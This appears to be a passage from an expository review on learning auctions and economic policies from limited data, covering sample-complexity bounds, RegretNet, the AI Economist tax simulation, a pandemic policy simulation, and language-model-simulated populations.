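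Cole and Roughgarden show that a seller who wants to come very close to the optimal revenue needs more records as the number of different bidders grows. With 100 bidders, the winner will typically be someone whose value is in the top 1% of his own distribution, so the seller needs enough records of each bidder to know what that top 1% looks like. When a bid is higher than any on record, the seller can't tell whether it is the most this bidder would ever offer or an ordinary draw from a long tail, and the optimal auction treats the two cases differently. One record per bidder is enough to earn a quarter of the optimal revenue. Auctions that don't depend on the details of the distributions can therefore do decently, but Cole and Roughgarden conclude that no auction gets close to the optimum for all such bidders without detailed knowledge of their distributions.

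### Caution instead of a smaller class

The t-level results suggest that a seller with little data should choose from a simpler class. Guo and colleagues get a better bound on the number of records needed without restricting the class. With two bidders, values between 0 and 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.01, their bound is on the order of 20,000 records, while the bound for t-level auctions is on the order of 2 million.

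Their seller considers every possible auction but deliberately underestimates demand. If a share q of the m recorded values are at or above some price, the seller lowers that share by a margin of about √(q(1 − q)/m), then finds the optimal auction for the lowered figures. In the opening example, the share of buyers who would pay £200 is 1%, and the margin is also about 1 percentage point, so the seller expects almost no revenue at £200. At £1 the share is 100% and the margin is zero, so the seller charges £1. This margin adjusts automatically to different kinds of distribution, whereas a guard would have to be set differently for each.

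The method works because a single-good auction earns at least as much as the seller predicted if bidders' true values tend to be higher than the seller assumed. A seller who underestimates demand is therefore unlikely to earn less than predicted, so underestimating removes the optimiser's curse and most of the overfitting. Guo and colleagues note that this revenue guarantee can fail when there are several goods.

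### Several goods

The choice of auction class matters more when the seller has several goods. In *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017) derive bounds on how much data the seller needs for many kinds of auctions and price lists. They start from the fact that, for any fixed set of buyers, profit changes linearly as the seller adjusts its prices, except where a buyer switches to a different purchase and profit jumps. The more such jumps a class allows, the more data the seller needs.

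Suppose two bidders compete for ten goods. The seller could run ten second-price auctions, each with the same reserve price for both bidders. If each bidder's values for the goods are independent and add up, the bound on the number of records doesn't grow with the number of goods, except through the larger sums at stake. The seller could also use an affine maximiser auction, a version of VCG that gives extra weight to some bidders and allocations. The bound for this class is about 14,000 times as high. Both are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller.

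Balcan and colleagues recommend subtracting an allowance for estimation error from each class's recorded profit and choosing the class with the highest result. This won't always be the simplest class, since a richer class is more likely to contain a very profitable rule. Suppose a cinema's records show a profit of £5.00 per customer with one ticket price, £5.60 with separate prices for four groups, and £6.50 with a price for each regular customer. If the allowances are £0.20, £0.40 and £2.00, the adjusted profits are £4.80, £5.20 and £4.50, so the cinema should charge by group.

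*Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) warns that the best auction in a class simple enough to learn may still earn less than the best auction overall. Guo and colleagues report that learning a near-optimal auction takes exponentially many samples in some multi-good problems. Balcan and colleagues describe earlier work by Cai and Daskalakis that guarantees a constant fraction of the optimal revenue when bidders' values for different goods are independent.

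### Auctions learned by neural networks

Since nobody knows the optimal auction for most problems with several goods, some researchers search for it with neural networks. Dütting and colleagues introduced the best-known method, RegretNet, in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). One network turns the bids into each bidder's chance of getting each good, and another sets the payments. Training raises the average payment on sampled values and penalises any gain a bidder could make by misreporting. These researchers call that gain "regret", meaning the bidder's regret rather than the designer's.

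The penalty is essential because, without it, a program that maximised payments from honest bids would choose auctions like the first-price auction. If two bidders with values between 0 and 1 bid honestly in a first-price auction, the seller appears to earn 2/3 on average, twice what it would earn from real bidders.

In three test problems, RegretNet earned 0.6–3.5% more than the better of two auctions from earlier families in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Bidders could gain less than 0.001 on average by misreporting, but as *ProportionNet* (2020) notes, honest bidding is a dominant strategy only if this gain is exactly zero. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which presents a successor to RegretNet, explains that settings chosen before training control the trade-off between revenue and the incentive to misreport. Part of the extra revenue may therefore come from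 the seller tolerating some of that incentive.

RegretNet's generalisation bound limits how far the sample's average gain from misreporting can be from the true average. The bound doesn't make the gain zero, and it can be loose. In *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023), which applies the method to selling information, a sample average of 0.001 gives upper confidence bounds of about 0.008 and 0.015 on the true average.

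The average gain can also be small even when a few bidders gain a lot. For example, it is 0.001 if one bidder in a hundred gains 0.1 and the rest gain nothing. And a bidder who gains very little may still cost the seller a lot, like the nearly indifferent buyers who sharply reduce the revenue from a finely tuned price list.

The measured gain from lying may also be too low. To find it, the program has to search for each bidder's most profitable lie. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) warns that the search can miss this lie, so the estimate can be far below the true gain. The estimate depends on how many starting points and steps the search uses. Since training rewards auctions in which the search finds no profitable lie, it may overfit to the check, favouring auctions where profitable lies are hard to find over ones where they don't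 exist. The paper proposes a measure that takes less computation and looks at misreports one good at a time.

RegretNet remains a common benchmark. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) finds that RegretNet, even with little tuning, beats Myerson's auction and the second-price auction on eight of twelve deliberately difficult distributions. The paper also reports verification times of 21 to 100 minutes for ten auctions. In a second-price auction, a bidder can verify that honest bidding is best with a four-row table.

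### Records that are wrong

All these bounds assume that the records come from the same distribution as future bidders. If a share γ of the records are wrong, for whatever reason, the recorded share of buyers who would pay a price p can be off by up to γ, and the estimated revenue by up to γp. By the basic inequality, a seller who considers prices up to H can then lose up to 2γH compared with the best of those prices, on top of any sampling error.

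The bound is the same whether the seller chooses between two prices or among a million, as long as the highest price is the same. With 1% of records wrong and prices up to £200, the bound is £4, which is useless for a good that most people value at £1. If the seller never charges more than £5, the bound is 10p. A small class of rules reduces the error from comparing many rules on limited data, but it reduces the damage from bad records only if it leaves out the rules those records could make look good.

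More data can even make a seller more vulnerable to wrong records. If 1% of a million records wrongly show a value of £200, the margin that Guo and colleagues subtract is tiny, because it protects against sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. A price of £200 then again appears to earn almost twice as much as a price of £1. A guard of 5% still rejects £200 because it doesn't shrink with more data.

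A seller can also have accurate records of bids when it needs to know bidders' values. Suppose its records come from first-price auctions with two bidders, whose values were uniform between 0 and 1 and who each bid half their value. If the seller treats these bids as values, it will set a reserve price of 0.25 in its next second-price auction instead of the optimal 0.5. It will then earn 0.375 on average instead of 0.417, however many bids it has recorded. It could recover the values by doubling the bids, but only if it knows how the bidders chose them, which depends on what they believed about each other.

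### Bidders who know that the seller is learning

Bidders may also change their bids to influence later prices. Suppose a bidder values a good at £10 and is the only bidder in a second-price auction without a reserve, so he gets the good free whatever he bids. Next week the seller will offer him another unit at the price he bid this week. If he bids £10, he pays £10 for the second unit and his total profit is £10. If he bids £1, he pays £1 for it and his total profit is £19. Bidding his true value is a dominant strategy when the first auction is the only one, but not when his bid sets the next price.

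Limiting the seller to a single reserve price doesn't remove this incentive, because that price is the number the man is manipulating. Having many bidders does reduce it. If the seller fits next week's price to 1,000 people's bids, one false bid changes the recorded demand at any price by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The seller could also limit each person's influence. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) does this with differential privacy, a technique originally meant to protect people's data. A government that sells spectrum to the same three mobile networks every few years can't rely on having many bidders.

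*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who has to keep participants honest while still learning about them. The main example is a firm that pays several people to label images and can't see the right answers. It can pay each person according to how their labels compare with the others', but it needs to know how the labels are related to set these payments. If the firm gets this wrong, people may do better by guessing, and their guesses then spoil the data the firm is learning from.

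The firm starts with a large uncertainty set and chooses the cheapest payments that keep people honest in every environment in that set. As honest labels come in, it shrinks the set and lowers the payments. With high probability, honesty remains each person's best choice throughout, provided the others are honest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total overpayment grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the overpayment per round falls tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000. Han and colleagues prove that no feasible adaptive design can do better in the worst case.

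Paying more than seems necessary provides the protection here, just as a slightly larger commission keeps an agent working when the principal has underestimated his costs. The payment rule is not simple, because it comes from an optimisation problem that the firm solves again as it learns. Han and colleagues point out that sellers in second-price auctions have an easier task, because a badly chosen reserve price doesn't give anyone a reason to lie in that auction. But they assume that participants care only about the current round, so their model does not cover the man who bid £1 to get a lower price the following week.

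## Tax and pandemic policies trained in simulation

Unlike a seller who fits an auction to past bids, a government considering a new kind of tax has no records of how real people behave under it. Some researchers therefore build a simulated economy, let simulated people learn to earn a living in it, and look for the policy that works best there. They can run the simulation as often as they like, but every run uses the same model.

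### Two levels of learning

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example. Four simulated people move around a small map, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each has a fixed skill that determines how much they earn from a house, and working lowers their utility. A planner taxes their incomes and divides the revenue equally among them. It uses the seven income brackets of the US federal tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. A neural network sets the rate for each bracket at the start of each of ten tax periods.

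Both the people and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, in this order:

1. The people learn to earn money without taxes.
2. Taxes come in gradually, as the highest rate the planner may set rises from 10% to 100%. At first the planner's choices are largely random, so the people learn to respond to many different taxes.
3. The planner increasingly favours rates that led to high welfare, and the people keep adapting.

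The order matters because the best choice for each side depends on what the other does. People who face high random taxes before they know how to earn may learn that work never pays. A planner that sets taxes for people who haven't yet adapted learns from responses that will change.

The planner's goal was to maximize the product of equality and total income. On that measure, the planner scored 16% higher than a tax based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which extends the single-rate formula to a full schedule. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%.

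A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reports a gain of 12% over the Saez tax with four people and 8.6% with ten. When the goal was instead a sum of utilities that gives more weight to people with low incomes, the gains were 8% and 2%. In a one-period economy that satisfies the assumptions of Saez's formula, the planner's tax rates closely matched the formula's. The training method therefore seems able to find the best tax for a given model, at least in a case simple enough to check.

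The Saez tax did worse in the larger game partly because its formula ignores trade. When the tax on the most skilled person rises, he buys less wood and stone, so the poorest people earn less even though their tax rates haven't changed. A standard regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with an assumed elasticity of about 3. For a government that wants only revenue, the single-rate formula gives a tax rate of 53% with the first elasticity and 25% with the second. Simulation can therefore reveal errors in a short formula, provided the simulated trade resembles real trade.

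### What simulated taxpayers cannot do

In the 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated people adapt to each policy. This answers part of the critique, since a planner that held behaviour fixed would make the same mistake as the central bank that expects nobody to notice higher inflation. But the people need a goal before they can learn, and the researchers chose it. Leaving out a constant, each person maximises

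C^(1 − η)/(1 − η) − L

where C is his money, L is the work he has done, and η determines how quickly extra money loses its value to him.

The choice of η can determine the tax rate. Suppose there is a single period with no grant, and a worker keeps a share 1 − t of what he earns. If η is below 1, his best amount of work is proportional to (1 − t)^((1 − η)/η), so the elasticity of his income is (1 − η)/η. The tax rate that raises the most revenue is 50% when η = 0.5 (an elasticity of 1) and 80% when η = 0.8 (an elasticity of 0.25). A well-trained planner would find the right rate in either case, but the researcher determines which case applies by setting η.

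The simulated people also have only the options that the program gives them. Because the game has ten tax periods, high earners could alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax, and they learned to do so without being programmed to. They couldn't hire a tax adviser, form a company or move abroad, so the planner never learned that high rates might lead people to do these things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that the planner's lead over other taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people having no responses outside the modelled actions.

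### Seven fixed rates and human players

The neural network could change its tax rates in response to everyone's money, trades and position on the map. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced these inputs with a row of ones and retrained the network. Its performance did not change across three training runs, so seven fixed rates may have been enough.

Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported, in a footnote, that linear planners did significantly worse in simulation than all the non-trivial taxes they compared. A linear planner with a constant term can also set seven fixed rates. If fixed rates are enough, the linear planners probably failed because they were hard to train or lacked a constant term, rather than because a good tax has to be complicated.

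The 2020 paper includes a test with people, which is rare in this research. Groups of four players, recruited online, earned real money in five-minute rounds of a similar game. They played under no taxes, the US schedule, the Saez tax and "Camelback", a fixed schedule that came from the trained planner and had high rates on middle incomes. In a first batch of 51 usable rounds, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and US taxes on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of 60, it did significantly better than all three on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

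This is encouraging, since the planner was trained without human players. People behaved differently from the simulated players, for example by blocking each other's access to wood and stone. But the researchers also removed trade from the game, made walking and collecting free, and divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated players. A government cannot adjust its brackets this way before it knows how people will respond to the tax.

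The players also never faced a planner that changed its rates during the game, so the test does not establish whether a fixed schedule transfers better than a flexible one. Anyone can read the seven rates, but Zheng and colleagues admit that they cannot explain their later schedules intuitively. The best rates changed when different people started in the half of the map with more resources. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts well, but it also means that a designer who is wrong about such details may choose the wrong schedule, even if that schedule is short.

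### A pandemic policy chosen for simplicity

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) applied the method to COVID-19 and limited the planner to simpler policies. In their simulation, 51 governors (one for each US state and Washington, D.C.) choose among ten levels of restrictions and must keep a new level for at least 28 days. The federal government chooses a payment of up to about $55 per person per day, which it can change every 90 days.

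Trott and colleagues chose log-linear policies because they wanted rules that are simple and explainable. Each level of restrictions gets a score, and the scores determine the odds:

score of level j in state i = b_ij + w_1j × input 1 + w_2j × input 2 + …

chance of level j = exp(score of level j) / sum of exp(score) over all ten levels

The inputs include unemployment, the current restrictions, and the numbers of infected, recovered and vaccinated people. All states share the weights w, but each has its own constants b.

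Suppose there are only two levels, "open" and "closed". "Open" always scores 0, and "closed" scores twice the percentage of people infected, minus 2. The chance of closing is then 27% when 0.5% of people are infected, 50% at 1%, and 88% at 2%. Anyone can see from the weights that more infections lead to more restrictions.

The full policy is less simple than its form suggests. The governors' rules contain 510 constants and roughly 100 shared weights. The federal rule has the same form, but it uses figures from all 51 places and chooses among 20 payments. This implies about 10,000 weights. A citizen could not work out by hand what the full policy will do. Each rule is also a lottery over levels, which is as hard to check as a lottery over contracts.

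To build the simulation, Trott and colleagues used data up to November 2020 to estimate how restrictions affect infections and jobs, and data from December 2020 to adjust the method. They then checked the simulation against data from early 2021. It explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths, after adjusting for population.

Welfare is a weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index. Trott and colleagues set the weight on health by assuming that the real policies had struck the best available balance between the two. Compared with the real policies in the same simulation, the trained policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% and improved welfare for 33 of the 51 state-level actors. The trained policies imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment.

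The 4.7% is a gain in the combined index, not in national income. It was also measured in the simulation used to optimise the policies, a practice that Bastani and colleagues criticised in studies of data-driven decisions. The gain also depends heavily on the objective. The trained federal government paid out only $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality, which partly explains why many states did not gain. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

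### Did simplicity make the policy robust?

Trott and colleagues tested the trained policies by changing how strongly restrictions affected transmission and unemployment in the simulation. They multiplied the effect on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and the effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The trained policies still beat the real ones for most combinations of these factors, except where the changes were large.

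No neural-network policy went through the same test, so the result cannot show that the log-linear form made the policies robust. Another likely explanation is that the trained policies could respond when infections or unemployment changed, while the real policies ran as a fixed sequence of past decisions. A heater with a thermostat handles an unexpectedly cold day better than one on a timer, whether the thermostat is simple or complicated. Real governors would also have responded to a different pandemic, so the comparison probably overstates the trained policies' advantage.

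The changes in the grid are also narrow. In the simulation, transmission equals a constant plus a slope times the restrictions in force 29 days earlier. The grid changes only the slope, so it doesn't cover a more contagious virus, which would raise the constant. The slope could also easily be wrong by more than 15%, since the simulation left much of the variation in deaths unexplained.

The whole grid also keeps the assumptions that there is one variant, nobody catches it twice and vaccines give full immunity. Suppose an infected person would infect two others if nobody were immune. Once half the population has recovered, that person infects only one, so it makes sense to relax restrictions as recoveries rise. If a new variant can infect everyone again, each infected person again infects two others. But the number of recovered people is still high, and the weight the rule gives it still favours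 relaxing restrictions. The rule tightens them only when new infections outweigh this effect.

The form of the policy did make errors easier to find. The published weights show a strong shift towards fewer restrictions as time passes, whatever the state of the pandemic. In the simulation this works, because every run has the same virus and vaccinations always begin in January 2021 at the same rate. In reality, the vaccines could have come late, and by the summer of 2021 the more contagious Delta variant was spreading across the US.

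Trott and colleagues noticed the weight on time and suggested that a designer might reduce or remove it. A neural network could also have learned to rely on the date, and that reliance would have been harder to notice. Here the rule's readable form exposed possible overfitting but did not prevent it.

### Restriction as regularisation

In statistics, regularisation means limiting a model, or penalising its complexity, so that it fits less noise. Restricting the class of allowed rules can likewise make a policy fit less noise. The economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleh Tetenov studied this in 2018 under the name empirical welfare maximisation. Suppose a government has run a trial that randomly assigned n people to receive a treatment or not. For each rule in a class, the government estimates what the average outcome would have been if that rule had decided whom to treat, then picks the rule with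 the highest estimate.

If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from the best rule in the class is at most of the order of

√(v/n)

where v is the largest number of people whom rules in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For rules that treat everyone below some income, v is 1. For rules that add up ten traits with different weights and treat everyone above a cutoff, v is 11. With 10,000 people and ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.033. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager later proved similar bounds for data in which people did not receive the treatment by lot.

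The government can also choose between classes of rules the way the cinema chose between ways of pricing, by subtracting a penalty for estimation error from each class's best estimated outcome. Suppose the best income rule has an estimated outcome of 0.50 and the best ten-trait rule has one of 0.52. If the penalties equal the bounds, the government picks the income rule if there are 10,000 people and the ten-trait rule if there are 40,000.

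In a simulation, however, the designer can make the sample size n as large as needed. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues used 400 million simulated steps in the main phase of training. With enough runs, the sampling error becomes small even for a rich class of policies. But the real data behind the simulation are still scarce. The pandemic study had data from 51 places, covering one virus and one history of policies, and running more simulations doesn't add to those data.

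As with wrong records of bids, a smaller class of policies helps only if it excludes those that exploit the model's errors. The log-linear class still included such policies because it allowed them to depend on the date. Removing the date as an input would have kept both a log-linear policy and a neural network from exploiting that error.

Linear policies can be fragile. In 1978, John Doyle showed that the best linear controller for a linear system with noisy measurements can leave the system unstable if the controls turn out to be even slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumed. Some of the three-parameter interest-rate rules failed in a similar way.

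Complicated policies can also transfer well. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block, using simulations in which friction, weights and sizes varied at random. On the real hand, a neural network with memory did better than one without, perhaps because it could infer the current conditions from recent movements. Varying the simulated conditions during training may matter more than the size of the policy. Unlike a robot's physics, however, taxpayers' behaviour may change in response to the policy.

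### Populations made of language models

Some recent simulations replace the reinforcement-learning taxpayers with large language models, so researchers don't have to write down every rule of behaviour. But they have to trust that the models respond as people would.

In *LLM Economist*, language models play up to 100 workers, each with a short biography based on US census statistics, who decide how many hours to work. Another language model proposes tax rates and revises them based on how welfare changes. Its schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with the US federal rates, while a Saez schedule tuned by grid search raised it by 114%.

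Gains this large depend on how the researchers defined welfare. They set the penalty for dissatisfaction with the tax so that a worker loses half his utility when he is one bracket away from what he wants. A planner can therefore achieve a large gain just by making simulated workers say they are satisfied. The biographies also draw on separate statistics for traits such as age and occupation, so they only approximate how these traits occur together in real people.

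*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over ten years. Its planner does better in the long run than the Saez tax, the US schedule and no taxes, with either of the two language models tested. The test varies the planner but not the kind of households, so it provides little evidence about errors in the simulated households.

Simulated people in the AI Economist always produce the most when there are no taxes, whereas those in TaxAgent produce the least. Zheng and colleagues measure income in the AI Economist and Wang and colleagues measure average wealth in TaxAgent, but a planner would still learn opposite lessons from the two populations. A test that rescales one response by 15% would never reveal this difference.

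| System | What the planner maximises | Who responds to the policy | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist, 2020 | Equality times productivity | Four learning agents | The same kind of agents, and human players under a fixed schedule |
| Pandemic study | Health and economic output | 51 learning governors | The same simulation with two responses rescaled |
| *LLM Economist* | Utilities, weighted towards low incomes | Up to 100 language-model workers | The same kind of workers |
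| TaxAgent | Equality times productivity | 50 language-model households | The same kind of households, with a second model as planner |
| Large Legislative Models | The planner's payoff in three games | Learning agents | The same kind of agents |

In the last of these, Gasztowtt and colleagues use a language model only as the planner. It reads a description of the game and the results of earlier policies, then proposes the next policy. It learned from fewer trials than the other methods. But on two of the three games, a simple search that mostly repeats the best policy so far and occasionally tries another matched or beat the AI Economist's planner. So a more complicated planner is not always better, even in the simulation that trains it.

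Researchers know of several systematic errors in simulated people. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that language models can match average survey answers, but that their answers vary too little and change with the prompt. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) likewise finds that people vary more than the leading models in a game about racing to develop AI.

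If simulated people vary too little, the planner can choose the wrong tax even when their average elasticity is right. Suppose half of a population has an elasticity of 0.1 and the other half 1.1, and both halves would earn the same without taxes. A single rate of about 78% raises the most revenue. If every simulated person instead has the average elasticity of 0.6, the planner chooses 62.5% and raises about 5% less from the real population.

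Language models may also adjust differently from people. In an experiment on social media debates, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) finds that the models changed their views more often than people did, but in smaller steps. None of the models reproduced the participants' initial views. According to the paper, such errors may build up over repeated rounds. If simulated taxpayers behave this way, they may respond smoothly to small tax changes that real taxpayers would ignore.

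Some researchers now compare simulated people with real data, although *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most language-model simulations are still not calibrated this way. *S²-MAS* (2026) checks simulated decision rules against the annual consumption of real Chinese households. It then applies the rules to 1,060 urban households and China's 2018 tax reform, which raised the monthly deduction from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. *PolicySim* (2026) trains simulated social-media users on data from one platform and tests them on another.

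Such checks are useful, but they test the simulated people rather than the optimised policy. A simulation can be accurate for past policies and wrong about the unusual policy that a planner rates highest. The treatment model had the same problem, since it was accurate almost everywhere except at the dose it recommended. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not base consequential decisions on these simulations without clear limits on how researchers build, validate and use them.

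### A test across populations

To find out whether simplicity protects a policy, researchers could train simple and complicated policies in one population and then run them, unchanged, in others:

1. **Choose the rule classes.** For an income tax, these could be a single rate, seven fixed rates, a log-linear rule and a neural network. A fixed formula with a few adjustable parameters would fall in between. TaxAI, a simulation that *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes, already uses one. All classes should have the same objective and the same amount of training.
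2. **Train each class twice.** One version learns in a single population and the other in several populations whose members have different tastes and options. The researchers should also train versions of the flexible policies with a penalty on complexity, and versions that cannot see the date or other suspicious inputs.
3. **Freeze the policies.** Nobody may adjust the rates or income brackets after seeing how the new population behaves.
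4. **Run them in new populations.** These should include learning agents with a different utility function, households based on another language model, and human players in a game with the same rules as the simulation.
5. **Measure the regret.** In each simulated population, the researchers train a new policy from scratch to estimate the best achievable welfare. With human players nobody can do this, so they can only compare the policies with each other.

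Suppose the neural network beats seven fixed rates by 6% in the simulated population it was trained on but does 10% worse than they do with human players. The fixed rates would then have protected the government from errors in the simulation. If a network trained on several populations does as well with people as the fixed rates do, varied training can provide the same protection without a simple rule. If the log-linear rule does no better than the network but both beat the fixed rates, their advantage comes from responding to events.

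Comparing two policies with human players would not be very expensive, at roughly $13,000 in payments to players. If welfare varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, the experiment needs about 565 independent rounds per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference. A round with four players cost about $11 in the 2020 experiment. Having the same groups play under both policies would probably reduce the number of rounds needed.

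Levin and Williams ran a similar test, without human participants, when they tried their interest-rate rules in five models they had not used to choose those rules. A tax experiment with people would still miss some important responses, because players in a five-minute game can block a rival's path to the wood but can't change careers, set up a company or leave the country. To include these responses, researchers would have to follow real taxpayers for years after a reform and compare what happened with predictions they had published before it began.
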